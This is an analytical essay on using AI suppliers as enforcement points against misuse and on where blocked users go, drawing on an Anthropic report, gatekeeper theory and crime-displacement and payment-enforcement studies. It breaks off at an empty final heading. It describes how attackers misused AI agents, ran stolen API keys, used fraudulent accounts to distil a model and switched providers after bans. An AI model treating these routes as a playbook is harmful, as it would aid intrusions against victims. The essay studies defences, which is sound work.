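# Cloud, Model-API and Chip Providers as Enforcement Points Against AI Misuse, and Where Blocked Users Go

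## Who supplies AI to a misuser, and why enforce through them

Enforcement through *intermediaries* means stopping a wrong by acting on firms that supply something the wrongdoer needs but don't commit the wrong themselves, such as the bank that moves a swindler's money or the company that rents a hacker a server. Governments have enforced rules this way for decades. International rules against money laundering require banks to verify their customers and stop illicit payments, and aviation rules require airlines to check who is boarding and turn some people away. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites both as precedents for putting similar duties on firms that rent out the computing power used for AI.

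Suppliers look like a promising point for enforcing rules against AI misuse, because hardly anyone who uses AI, including those who misuse it, could build it alone. Governments can require licenses for chip exports, cloud companies can suspend customers, and the companies that train AI models can close accounts. How much these measures reduce harm depends on who the suppliers are and what people do after one of them refuses service.

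### One intrusion and its suppliers

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, publishes accounts of the misuse it catches. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes a French-speaking criminal using the name "frkoo". Anthropic suspects frkoo of working with ShinyHunters, a group that steals data in bulk and threatens to leak it unless the victim pays.

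frkoo rented ten servers from Amazon's cloud business. The servers downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, took them apart and searched the code for passwords and access keys that programmers had carelessly left inside. Working keys went straight to a group on the messaging app Telegram. A second pipeline gathered stolen access tokens for GitHub, the site where many programmers store their code. Between them, the two pipelines opened the door to most of the victims that Anthropic could tie to frkoo. The end product was a shop for stolen payment-card records, complete with a map of the cardholders' addresses, which customers reached through Telegram and through a web address that imitated the French national police.

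Suspected members of the group used Claude to find weak systems, break into them and steal data. Another suspected member took login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents (models that carry out a chain of steps by themselves) doing nearly all the work. For some of this, the group used API keys, the password-like codes that identify a program to an AI provider, which it had stolen from its victims' systems. It used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations and do further work on frkoo's shop, while the provider's records listed someone else as the customer.

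The supply chain begins with AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that models need. Firms such as Nvidia design them, and exporters and distributors sell them to buyers abroad, often inside complete servers. A *compute provider* buys accelerators in bulk and rents out their power. Heim and colleagues explain that even AI companies often rent, because a data centre with tens of thousands of accelerators is so expensive to build. Anthropic, for example, has partnerships with Amazon and Google. The model developer, in this case Anthropic, sells access through its own app and through an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests and receive answers. A reseller may buy access from the developer and sell it on to users under its own account. frkoo's group stole its access instead of buying it. The last link is the application, which connects a model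 to tools and tasks. It may be an ordinary coding assistant or something like PentAGI, a framework for running attacks that anyone can download.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, a 2025 study of AI supply chains, sorts these firms into similar layers and adds that the largest infrastructure companies often run the services in between as well. Amazon, for example, rented frkoo the ten servers and is also a partner of the firm whose model the group used. It would not have seen the whole intrusion from either position. Telegram, GitHub, the app stores and whoever registered the fake police address each handled another part of it, and none of them was supplying AI.

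The case is good evidence of who the suppliers are, but weak evidence of how common such intrusions are, because Anthropic selected notable cases from those it had detected. It also leaves open what the group did after losing its accounts.

### Training a model, running it, giving it away

Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model's output fits a huge body of examples. For a leading model, this takes thousands of accelerators weeks or months. Running the finished model is called inference, and each request uses a few chips briefly.

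The difference matters for *know-your-customer* (KYC) rules, which oblige a firm to verify who a customer is, and often what they want the service for, before serving them. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the point of use, describes customers who train large models as few, identifiable and committed to long jobs, whereas requests to a running model are tiny, arrive in enormous numbers and are often generated by other programs. A rule that suits training may be close to useless for requests to running models, which is where most misuse occurs, including frkoo's.

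Where the weights are matters just as much. A *hosted model* stays on its provider's computers, and users reach it through an app or an API, as they do with Claude. With an *open-weight model*, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of the European Union's AI Act, notes in its discussion of theft that whoever holds a model's weights can get round the safeguards and put the model back into use in unsafe forms. The same is true when a developer publishes the weights, and the developer then has no account to close. The only remaining supplier is whoever provided the hardware, which may be a compute provider that can still cut the user off, or a shop that sold the user a graphics card and has no control over how it is used.

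Open-weight models tend to match the best hosted models only after a delay, called the *open-weight lag*. Until then, the best hosted models have capabilities that no downloadable model offers.

### What each kind of misuse needs

Anthropic sorts the misuse it found into seven areas, among them cyber operations, fraud, surveillance and weapons. Much of the policy argument concerns cybercrime, fraud, abusive images such as fake nudes of real people, help with making weapons, and the unauthorised copying of a model's abilities. Developers copy these abilities through *distillation*, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers.

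| Misuse | What it needs from AI suppliers | What it needs from other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | A model able to act as an agent, an application that links it to hacking tools, often rented servers | Domain names, web hosting, messaging apps |
| Fraud | Fluent text, voices or pictures, for which a modest model will often do | Phone and messaging services, app stores, banks |
| Abusive images | An image model, which may be open-weight and run on one graphics card | Websites, app stores and payment firms, if the maker sells the images or the service |
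| Weapons help | A model with expert scientific knowledge, and very little computing power | Sellers of materials and equipment |
| Distillation | The particular hosted model that the copier wants to imitate, through many accounts, and then chips for training | Services that disguise who holds the accounts |

Misusers have the least choice of supplier in distillation, because a firm that wants to copy Claude has to get answers from Claude. Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. People do not go to that trouble for a product they can easily replace. By contrast, someone making fake nudes at home may not need any AI company's continuing permission.

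How much a cybercriminal loses when cut off from AI depends on their skill. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a novice who breached 14 companies while AI agents did the legwork. Without the agents, such a person could probably do little, whereas an experienced intruder would still have tools, contacts and skill. But even the novice used products from two competing developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* reports that a group named CyberCartel ran agents on models from Anthropic, SpaceX and the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI against more than 400 Latin American financial targets. If one developer closes the group's accounts, it can switch to another's models the same afternoon.

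### Kraakman's gatekeepers

Lawyers had a theory of this kind of enforcement before the web existed. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who neither committed a wrong nor chiefly gained from it, but could have prevented it. He used the term "gatekeeper liability" for liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and proposals to punish employers who hire illegal immigrants. This liability usually supplements punishment of the wrongdoer.

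Kraakman set four tests for enforcing rules through gatekeepers, and Zittrain (2006) applied them to the internet in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*. First, the misconduct must be serious and impossible to deter with any practicable penalty on the wrongdoer. Second, gatekeepers must have no private reason to prevent it, or too weak a one. Third, they must be able and willing to stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them. Fourth, legal rules must be able to make gatekeepers detect it at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, whose dealings with the gatekeeper become slower or harder.

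AI misuse passes the first test fairly easily, at least where the misuser is anonymous and abroad, but the second is more doubtful. Mann, in *The promise of Internet intermediary liability*, argued that online intermediaries are often the cheapest enforcers, because they are easy to identify and can monitor users at low cost, while the users hide. He made an exception for hacking, viruses and phishing, because he thought market pressure was already pushing intermediaries to act and liability would add little. Anthropic's investigations partly fit that view. But market pressure is strongest when a firm's own customers suffer, and the victims of an AI-run intrusion are mostly not customers of the company whose model was used.

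AI has the most trouble with the third test, and file sharing shows why. Grokster, a company that distributed a file-swapping program, lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005. Zittrain observed that the loss made no practical difference to how people spread and used that kind of software, because the newest versions had removed the central service that a court could shut down. He expected regulators to turn next to the people who wrote the software. Open-weight models put regulators in much the same position, except that they can still try the hardware provider.

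Kraakman's distinction between gatekeeper roles helps show how much work detection takes. A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing to the authorities. A bouncer refuses to deal with people who look bad on some simple measure. A chaperone has a long relationship with the client, understands the client's business and can steer it, which is by far the most demanding role. A chip exporter checking a buyer's name against a list is a bouncer. A model provider, whose computers process every request, could attempt something closer to chaperoning, but Zittrain had already noted how hard that is for an online service with masses of varied content and no deep knowledge of its users.

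Sceptics apply an even stricter test. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that such liability is justified only if adding it to the direct punishment of individuals and companies deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives. Blocking some misuse is not enough, because the money spent on checking customers could have gone to investigators or to fixing the software that intruders exploit.

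### Watching a hub and cutting people off from it

States use the same method against one another. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, start from the observation that economic networks tend to grow around a few heavily connected hubs. Their main example is SWIFT, the cooperative whose messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977, and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Each bank that joined made it more useful to the others and harder to leave.

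A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch the people who use it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to cut them off, which they call the chokepoint effect. A state may have the first power without the second. The United States and its allies had both in financial messaging. Over the internet, the United States could require the companies at the hubs to hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make them shut other countries out.

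The two uses also conflict. An AI company that leaves a suspected hacker's account open for another week learns the hacker's tools and targets, but more people are harmed during that week. Closing the account at once protects those people, but the company can no longer monitor the hacker.

A *chokepoint* is an intermediary, or a small group of them, that users need and cannot quickly or cheaply replace. Whether a provider is a chokepoint depends on how long a refused customer takes to find a replacement, what it costs, and how much worse it is, not on the provider's size. Farrell and Newman distinguish the power of a hub from the power that comes with a large market, and they doubt that their argument applies to goods that many sellers offer without any shared network. A cloud company with millions of customers is not a chokepoint for someone who wants an ordinary server, because many other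 firms rent them out. SWIFT is a chokepoint despite being small compared with the banks it serves, because a bank without it would struggle to do business abroad.

So a firm can be a chokepoint for one user and not for another. The provider of the strongest hosted model is a chokepoint for a company trying to copy that model, but probably not for someone writing scam emails. For a hacker, it may be a chokepoint only until an open-weight model catches up. A group of firms is a chokepoint only if its members refuse the same people. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might be hard to replace together, but a user banned by only one of them can turn to the other two.

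### The five conditions

Enforcement through an AI supplier reduces harm only if five conditions hold. They partly restate Kraakman's tests, and they make explicit what his tests only imply about total harm and the passage of time.

The first is *dependence*, meaning that the misuser must need the intermediary. One objection is that the misuser can switch suppliers or do without one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates cutting off cloud customers as a measure that works today, but notes that customers can move to providers in less regulated countries and that the measure cannot reach machines on their owners' premises. *Beyond Training* cites a scholar named Alexander, who goes further and argues that capable open-weight models have made control through computing power partly obsolete.

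*Detection* requires that the intermediary can tell misuse from lawful use, but an intruder and a tester hired by the victim may type identical requests. They may even be the same person. HackerOne is a site where companies pay outsiders to report security holes. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 through it from two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted.

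A firm that can detect misuse must also want to act, and to act against the right people. This is the condition of *incentive*. *Reluctant Guardians* (2015), discussing the Enron scandal, points out that accountants, lawyers and bankers exist mainly to sell services, and that catching wrongdoers is at best a sideline. A model provider likewise earns money from the customer it ought to refuse. Heavy penalties can overcorrect, because the firm's safest course may then be *over-blocking*, or refusing lawful users who merely look risky.

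*Net reduction* means that the people who lose access do less harm in total, wherever they go next. *Displacement*, in which the blocked activity continues with another supplier, tool, place or method, works against it. If a ban only moves a hacker from one model to another, the first company records less misuse but the hacker's victims are no better off. Net reduction is related to dependence but is a separate condition. A ban can do good even where the supplier is replaceable, because some users who could switch will not bother. Some users who cannot switch may still do harm by taking up a cruder crime that needs no AI.

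The last requirement is *durability*. Using the lever must not prompt its targets to build substitutes that make it useless, but a cut-off gives them a strong reason to do so. Before the First World War, Britain held a near monopoly over the communications on which international trade relied. According to the historian Heidi Tworek, whom Farrell and Newman cite, Germany responded to British control of undersea cables by trying to develop wireless. SWIFT began in a similar way. In the 1970s the bank that later became Citibank was building its own messaging system, and rival banks in Europe and America set up SWIFT together because they worried about depending on that system, even though Citibank's predecessor had not cut any of them off.

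Farrell and Newman nonetheless expect established hubs to last for the short to medium term, because a challenger has to persuade many users to move at once. AI suppliers have less of that protection, since a hacker can switch models without needing anyone else to switch. Users stay with an AI supplier mainly because it is hard to make chips or train models as good as the ones it sells.

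## Displacement and how to measure it

The standard objection to preventing crime by removing opportunities is that offenders will go elsewhere, as when a burglar deterred by a better lock breaks into the house next door. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for US police, sorts displacement into five kinds. All five apply to AI misuse if switching suppliers counts as a change of place.

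| What changes | Street crime | AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A drug market moves to another park | A banned user opens an account with a rival provider |
| Time | Robbers wait until the patrols end | A fraud group pauses until a wave of account closures has passed |
| Target | Burglars switch from homes to shops | Extortionists turn from banks to small firms with weaker defences |
| Method | Burglars use the front door after the city gates the back alley | A hacker runs an open-weight model, or goes back to working by hand |
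| Type of offence | Robbers take up petty theft | A scammer who has lost a voice-cloning tool sells stolen passwords |

Some criminologists add a sixth kind, offender displacement, in which new people replace those who were arrested or gave up. Guerette calls this "replacement" and uses "displacement" only for changes that the same offender makes. For example, if a provider bans someone who sells hacking tools built on its model, the seller may quit while the customers find another.

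Enforcement can reduce harm even when it displaces crime. Guerette calls displacement benign when the new crime does less harm than the old one, as when robbers turn to shoplifting, and malign when it does more.

With *evasion*, the user stays with the same supplier under a disguise, such as a false name or a reseller's account. The provider still processes that user's requests and may catch the user again, but it can't see the requests of a user who has moved to a competitor. With *deterrence*, the offender stops, or never starts, because the risk or effort outweighs the reward. Guerette describes a London street prostitution market where many of the women gave up the trade after street closures and intensive policing, and few seem to have moved to other areas.

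Sometimes harm also decreases outside the targeted area, which criminologists call *diffusion of benefits*. On the Kirkholt public housing estate in England, extra protection for some houses reduced burglary across the whole estate. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains that offenders often know about new measures but overestimate how far they reach. Similarly, if criminals believed that every AI company reported suspicious requests to the police, some might avoid even the companies that reported nothing.

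### What the reviews of crime prevention found

Guerette and Kate Bowers examined evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing the setting of a crime so that it becomes harder, riskier or less rewarding. They could look for displacement or diffusion in 102 of the evaluations, and made more than 570 checks in total. They found displacement in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%.

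One of Guerette's examples resembles know-your-customer rules. New identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, with no evidence that the fraudsters had moved to other likely crimes.

The reviews contain much less evidence on how often displacement was complete. Guerette and Bowers could compare the crime displaced with the crime prevented in only 13 of the 102 evaluations, and in those, any crime that moved elsewhere tended to be less than the crime prevented. John Eck's older review of 33 studies found substantial displacement in three. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, in *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, cautions that many of the evaluations behind the 26% had weak designs, and that reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement.

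Later reviews used meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies and gives more weight to the precise ones. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, pooled 16 studies of police operations. Crime in the surrounding areas did not change significantly, though the trend was towards diffusion. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, analysed 40 tests of what happened around small, high-crime places that police had targeted, and also found diffusion more likely than displacement. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of measures in larger areas, found displacement uncommon too.

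*Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga and two co-authors, 2024) reviews police work on problems such as abandoned buildings and open drug dealing. Of 30 tests, 14 found only diffusion of benefits, three only displacement, three a mixture and ten no effect either way. Pooling 22 of the tests, the review reports that crime near the treated places fell by 24% relative to crime near the control places. This overstates the fall. The review's formula divides crime before by crime after, so its ratio of 1.24 means a fall of about 19%.

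In a large experiment in Bogotá, by contrast, crime did appear to move. The city increased policing and services on randomly chosen streets from a set of 1,919 with high crime. In *Place Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) found modest effects on those streets, while crime, especially property crime, moved to nearby streets. They could rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2–3%. In their review, Braga and Turchan question the comparison because some treated streets lay next to others in the experiment. In the published version, Blattman and colleagues (2021) write that crimes with a sustained motive seem more likely to move than crimes of passion. This matters for AI because fraud, extortion and the copying of models all have a sustained motive.

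The reviews show that displacement does not always cancel out prevention, but their percentages are a poor guide to AI. Nearly half of Guerette and Bowers's checks for displacement concerned movement to other places, and police studies usually look only at the streets around the target. Guerette argues that offenders prefer places and methods they know, so displacement declines with distance, and even determined offenders lose time learning a new area. Switching AI models requires little learning, because a rival model accepts the same plain-language instructions. Professional misusers of AI will therefore probably move more often than the offenders in those studies. People who misused a model only because it was easily available may not bother to switch, like Guerette's casual shoplifter, who will not cross town to steal the odd item.

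### The weighted displacement quotient

A finding that "some displacement occurred" is of little use without knowing how much crime the measure prevented. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) to compare the two. It uses crime counts from before and after the measure in a target area (R), a buffer area where displaced crime would probably go (D), and a control area that the measure should not affect (C). The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives it as follows:

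WDQ = (D after ÷ C after − D before ÷ C before) ÷ (R after ÷ C after − R before ÷ C before)

Suppose that police target one neighbourhood and count these crimes (the numbers are invented):

| Area | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Target (R) | 200 | 100 |
| Buffer (D) | 100 | 100 |
| Control (C) | 500 | 400 |

The buffer's count stayed the same, but it should have dropped to 80 because crime in the control area fell by a fifth. The buffer's ratio to the control area rises from 0.20 to 0.25, while the target's falls from 0.40 to 0.25. The WDQ is 0.05 ÷ −0.15, or about −0.33, so displacement cancelled about a third of the benefit. The police prevented 60 crimes in the target area, but 20 extra crimes occurred in the buffer, for a net gain of 40.

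When the intervention has reduced crime in the target area, a WDQ above zero indicates diffusion. A value between 0 and −1 indicates partial displacement, −1 means that displacement cancelled the whole benefit, and anything lower means that the intervention did more harm than good. The quotient becomes erratic when crime in the target area has barely changed, because its denominator is then close to zero. It also counts a shoplifting and a stabbing equally unless the researcher weights them. Its value depends on the choice of buffer, because it doesn't detect displacement to places outside the buffer.

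### A model for an intermediary

AI providers have no surrounding streets, but a simple formula can do the same accounting with shares of harm:

Net reduction = c × (1 − d × e)

Here c is the share of harmful activity that the intermediary cuts off, d is the share of that activity that resumes elsewhere, and e is how effective the resumed activity is compared with before. The values below are illustrative and don't come from any study.

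Take 100 units of harm, with c = 0.4, d = 0.7 and e = 0.6. The provider cuts off 40 units and leaves 60 untouched. Of the 40, 28 resume elsewhere, but with worse tools they do only 16.8 units of harm. Total harm falls to 76.8, a reduction of about 23%. About 22% of what remains now happens where the provider can't see it. The result changes quickly if the substitute is better:

| Effectiveness elsewhere (e) | Harm resumed elsewhere | Total harm | Change in harm | Share of remaining harm out of the provider's sight |
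|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16.8 | 76.8 | −23% | 22% |
| 1 | 28 | 88 | −12% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 42 | 102 | +2% | 41% |

The provider's own records would look the same in all three cases, with 40% of the harmful activity gone.

People usually choose the better tool first, but e can exceed 1 if a user had stayed with a familiar model that refused some requests and, after a ban, finds one that refuses none. The value can also change over time. For a hacker who moves to a weaker open-weight model, e may start at 0.6 and rise towards 1 as such models catch up.

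Enforcement reduces harm when d × e is below 1 and increases it when d × e is above 1. With d at 0.7, the break-even value of e is about 1.43. The share cut off, c, changes only the size of the effect, so better detection makes matters worse once d × e exceeds 1. If a researcher could count all the harm in the right places, Bowers and Johnson's WDQ would equal −(d × e), or −0.42 in the first row of the table.

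The value of e should be averaged over the harm that resumes, not over everyone the provider banned. Suppose half the harm cut off came from skilled intruders, who all resume at full strength, and half from novices, 40% of whom resume at a fifth of their former strength. Across everyone blocked, d averages 0.7 and e averages 0.6, as in the first row, which gives a reduction of about 23%. The true reduction is about 18%, because the people who come back are mostly the effective ones.

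Delay also lowers d. A group that needs three months to rebuild its operation has a d of 0.75 over the first year, even if it then resumes completely, and the people it would have harmed in those months are spared. The formula leaves out diffusion, which would increase the gain, and the arrival of newcomers to replace those who quit, which would reduce it. It also leaves out the harm to lawful users who lose access by mistake.

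### Why this is hard to measure for AI

Estimating d would require a list of blocked people and a way to follow them. Providers have only lists of closed accounts, and a person may hold many accounts or share one with others. Once an account closes, the provider sees nothing more unless the user returns. A rival provider sees only a new customer, and an open-weight model on a private computer sends no records to anyone. Victims seldom know whether a criminal used AI, let alone which model. Guerette notes that street offenders can disappear from the statistics in a similar way, by moving to another jurisdiction or to offences that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

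Other causes of misuse can also change at the same time as a ban. In the month that one company closes a thousand accounts, another may release a stronger model, a third may loosen its safeguards, and police may arrest a gang. Customers of a rival whose rules did not change make a poor control group, because banned users are likely to join that rival. Harm would then rise in the control group as it fell at the first company, making the ban look more effective than it was. Guerette says that control and displacement areas must not overlap for this reason. A thousand banned users scattered over services with hundreds of millions of customers would also be too few to cause a visible increase.

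Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative moves activity to places with less oversight. The evidence includes chip smuggling, the growth of open-weight models, and a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This evidence is consistent with displacement but does not measure it, because none of it tracks blocked users to another supplier. Open-weight models might have grown as fast without any restrictions, and the survey does not show how many employees obeyed the ban.

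Payments research has come closer to measuring displacement, because researchers could count the customers that some illicit services lost after PayPal acted against them. A comparable study of AI would begin before enforcement, by measuring the harm the targeted group was doing. It would also need a fair comparison, which a provider could get by introducing a new rule in some countries before others, or by comparing accounts just above and just below the score that triggers a ban. Randomly delaying bans would give a more reliable result, but it would leave known misusers active, so a provider could justify it only for minor abuse.

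The researchers would then have to find the banned users again. Competing providers could match identifiers through a trusted third party, without showing one another their customer lists. Investigators outside those companies could look for the same servers, cryptocurrency wallets or malicious code. Policing researchers have followed people as well as places. Braga and Turchan's review includes a Washington study that tracked a group of repeat offenders and a Jersey City study that interviewed people after their arrest, and neither found much displacement. Interviews with convicted fraudsters could show what they tried after a ban and how well it worked, although those who get caught may be less adaptable than the rest.

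A study of displacement should measure harm to victims, such as money stolen or systems breached, because a fall in closed accounts could mean either less misuse or worse detection. It should also cover people who were never banned, to detect diffusion, and newcomers who replace those who quit. It should run long enough for substitutes to improve. Guerette notes that displacement may emerge gradually, yet most evaluations of crime prevention follow events for less than two years.

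## Evidence from card payments

Researchers can buy from illegal online shops, see which bank takes the money and watch what the shops do when that bank cuts them off. Several teams did this between 2010 and 2017, first studying sellers of pills and pirated software and then people who rented out cyberattacks. The computer scientist Damon McCoy worked on all of these studies, so they share methods and perhaps blind spots.

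### The five parties to a card payment

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes at least five parties to every card payment. The cardholder types a card number into the merchant's website. The merchant passes it to its own bank, the *acquiring bank*, which sends a payment request over a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the *issuing bank*, which gave the customer the card. The issuing bank checks, among other things, that the customer has the money, and sends its approval back along the same route. About a day later, the money moves from the issuing bank to the acquiring bank.

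Illegal sellers have more trouble getting an acquiring bank than the other services they need. Customers can dispute a payment months afterwards, and if the merchant has disappeared by then, the bank has to cover the loss. Many banks therefore refuse businesses such as online pharmacies. Those that accept them may ask for a record of past sales and disputes, and charge much more than they charge an ordinary shop. They also commonly hold back 10% of the merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A seller can replace a lost web domain within minutes for a few dollars, but one who loses a bank may forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars in held-back revenue and spend weeks finding another.

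### From a billion spam links to three banks

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), looked for the part of the spam business where spammers had the fewest alternatives. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and picked out those selling medicines, fake luxury goods and counterfeit software. These sites belonged to 45 *affiliate programmes*, businesses that run the online shop, take the payments, arrange delivery and pay independent advertisers, including spammers, a commission on each sale.

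The researchers then placed orders with the main programmes. They used prepaid Visa cards from a company that shared its transaction records with them, so they could see which bank took each seller's payments. Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 were approved. One order shows how widely the business was spread across countries. A network of hijacked computers sent an email advertising Viagra. Its link used a domain from a Russian registrar, a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page ran on a machine in Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills arrived ten days later from Chennai in India.

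Only 13 banks handled the 76 approved purchases, and three banks served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam. The 95% figure measures advertising, and the programmes that sent the most email may not have sold the most. The researchers also assumed that every site in a programme used the same bank, though they found only two exceptions in their purchases.

Domain registration was concentrated too. NauNet, a Russian registrar, handled almost 40% of the advertised domains. But this gave it little power over spammers, because any it dropped could choose from hundreds of other registrars and buy a new domain for less than a dollar. By contrast, a new merchant account took days or weeks to get, and the researchers found no middleman who would provide one in under five days.

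Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many programmes had changed banks, but only one bank from outside the original set appeared. They proposed a blacklist that US issuing banks would use to refuse certain kinds of payment to the banks that served spammers. They expected that a modest number of test purchases could update the list faster than sellers could open new accounts. They had measured how few banks served spammers but had not tested what happened when one refused.

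### Software sellers closed, medicine sellers moved

Card companies and brand owners soon began to apply pressure of this kind. McCoy and colleagues describe the rules that Visa introduced in June 2011, which classed medicine sales as high-risk, along with gambling and some kinds of direct marketing. To sign up a new high-risk online merchant, a bank now needed $100 million in equity capital and a good record in Visa's risk programmes. From that December, middlemen who handled such merchants also had to register. Visa also raised its fines, which grew with each further violation, and could ultimately stop a bank from offering merchant accounts. Such rules also burden lawful firms in the same categories. Critics later made this complaint about Operation Choke Point, a US government campaign directed at banks with risky customers.

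Brand owners could trigger these penalties. A software company would buy a counterfeit copy of its own product by card, for a few tens of dollars. The card network would then identify the acquiring bank from the transaction and require it to act against the seller.

To test whether this worked, McCoy and colleagues ordered repeatedly over two years from 40 affiliate programmes, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling counterfeit software. Of their 676 attempts, 429 succeeded. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints against the programmes' merchant accounts. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

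Sellers also drop accounts for reasons of their own, so the researchers compared accounts that had drawn a complaint with accounts that had not. Each time an account went out of use, they looked at where their next order from the same programme went:

| Next order from the same programme | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
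|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints drove both kinds of seller away from their banks. Most medicine sellers moved to another bank, and the researchers' orders from them failed no more often after a complaint than without one, but software sellers became more likely to stop taking orders. Sixteen accounts is a small sample, and some orders may have failed because the seller recognised the researchers. Still, messages among the sellers support the finding. In late November 2011, one software programme told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and it was closing while it looked for another. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," wrote a member of a Russian-language forum, using the trade's term for counterfeit software.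 A week later, a post announced that all such programmes had closed.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. A large software manufacturer pursued every programme and then each new account it opened, so even banks that specialised in risky clients had no reason to accept one. Complaints about medicines were less consistent, and the medicine sellers were richer and better organised. Being forced to change banks still hurt them, because they often left behind more than $1 million at the old one.

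The effect of both campaigns on buyers is unknown. Someone who could no longer pay for counterfeit software by card might have bought the real product, downloaded a free pirated copy or gone without. The study measured how the sellers' business fared, which is closer to the share of activity cut off than to the net reduction in harm.

### How the sellers adapted

Some sellers tried to keep out test buyers by phoning new customers or asking them for identity documents. This made it harder to bring complaints, but it also drove away real customers. After one medicine programme started requiring photo identification, one of its advertisers reported that only about 10% of orders were going through.

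Other sellers exploited the rule that only a brand's owner could complain about sales under that brand. Two software programmes removed the complaining company's products and kept selling counterfeits of other companies' software through the same banks. Several medicine sellers switched from brand-name to generic drugs to avoid complaints, even though American customers might not recognise the generics.

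Sellers most often responded by disguising what the customer had bought. Each card payment carries a code for the type of business. When McCoy and colleagues began their purchases in 2010, close to 90% of the medicine sales carried the right code. After Visa singled out the codes for medicines, sellers began to label their sales as cosmetics or groceries, and by the last two months of the study almost 70% carried a wrong code. Some sellers also ran their payments through unrelated businesses, in one case a Spanish car rental agency. This evasion was fragile because many banks closed such accounts as soon as they learned of them, without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

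A few programmes tried to replace card payments with money transfers, PayPal or Bitcoin. By 2012, McCoy and colleagues had seen no sign that this was working for the software sellers who tried it.

### PayPal and the attack renters

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called "booters" rent out these attacks by subscription, often for a few dollars a month, to customers such as gamers who want to knock an opponent offline. Karami, Park and McCoy (2016) found in *Stress Testing the Booters* that booters earned too little to afford their own card-processing accounts, which would have cost $25,000 to $50,000 each. Most relied on PayPal, and one, Asylum Stresser, had collected 99.4% of its revenue through it.

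From April to June 2014, Karami and colleagues used automated programs to record which PayPal accounts the booters were using. They reported the accounts to PayPal, which investigated and froze them along with the money inside. The researchers kept monitoring for about seven weeks. Their analysis covers 23 services that could accept PayPal at least half the time beforehand.

Before the reports began, 70–80% of these services had working sites that could take PayPal on a typical day. That share fell to about 50% within a day or two and to a low of around 10%, then moved between 10% and 30%. The average PayPal account lasted 7.84 days before PayPal acted and 3.07 days afterwards. Seven services closed, and most of the rest switched to other payment methods. Two services avoided long interruptions by constantly replacing their accounts, with one using 22 and the other 17.

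There was no comparison group, but such a sudden drop on the day the reporting started is hard to attribute to anything but the reporting. The researchers were more cautious about whether the effect would last, because they had watched for only a short time. "Active" also refers only to PayPal. A booter counted as inactive could still sell attacks for Bitcoin, so the fall to 10% is by itself weak evidence of how many attacks took place.

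The effect on attacks depended on whether customers would go to the trouble of buying Bitcoin. Karami and colleagues found that 15% of people who registered with Asylum Stresser, and 23% at another booter that took PayPal, bought a subscription. At Lizard Stresser, which took only Bitcoin, fewer than 2% did. Lizard Stresser had been in the news and probably attracted people who were just curious, so the payment method can't explain the whole gap. But in 42 of the 225 requests to its support desk, users asked for a way to pay by PayPal. One would-be attacker wrote that he wanted to buy at once but had no bitcoins. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported on KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that more than half a dozen booters had moved to Bitcoin after PayPal acted, and that they lost many of their active customers as a result.

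### What one booter's accounts revealed

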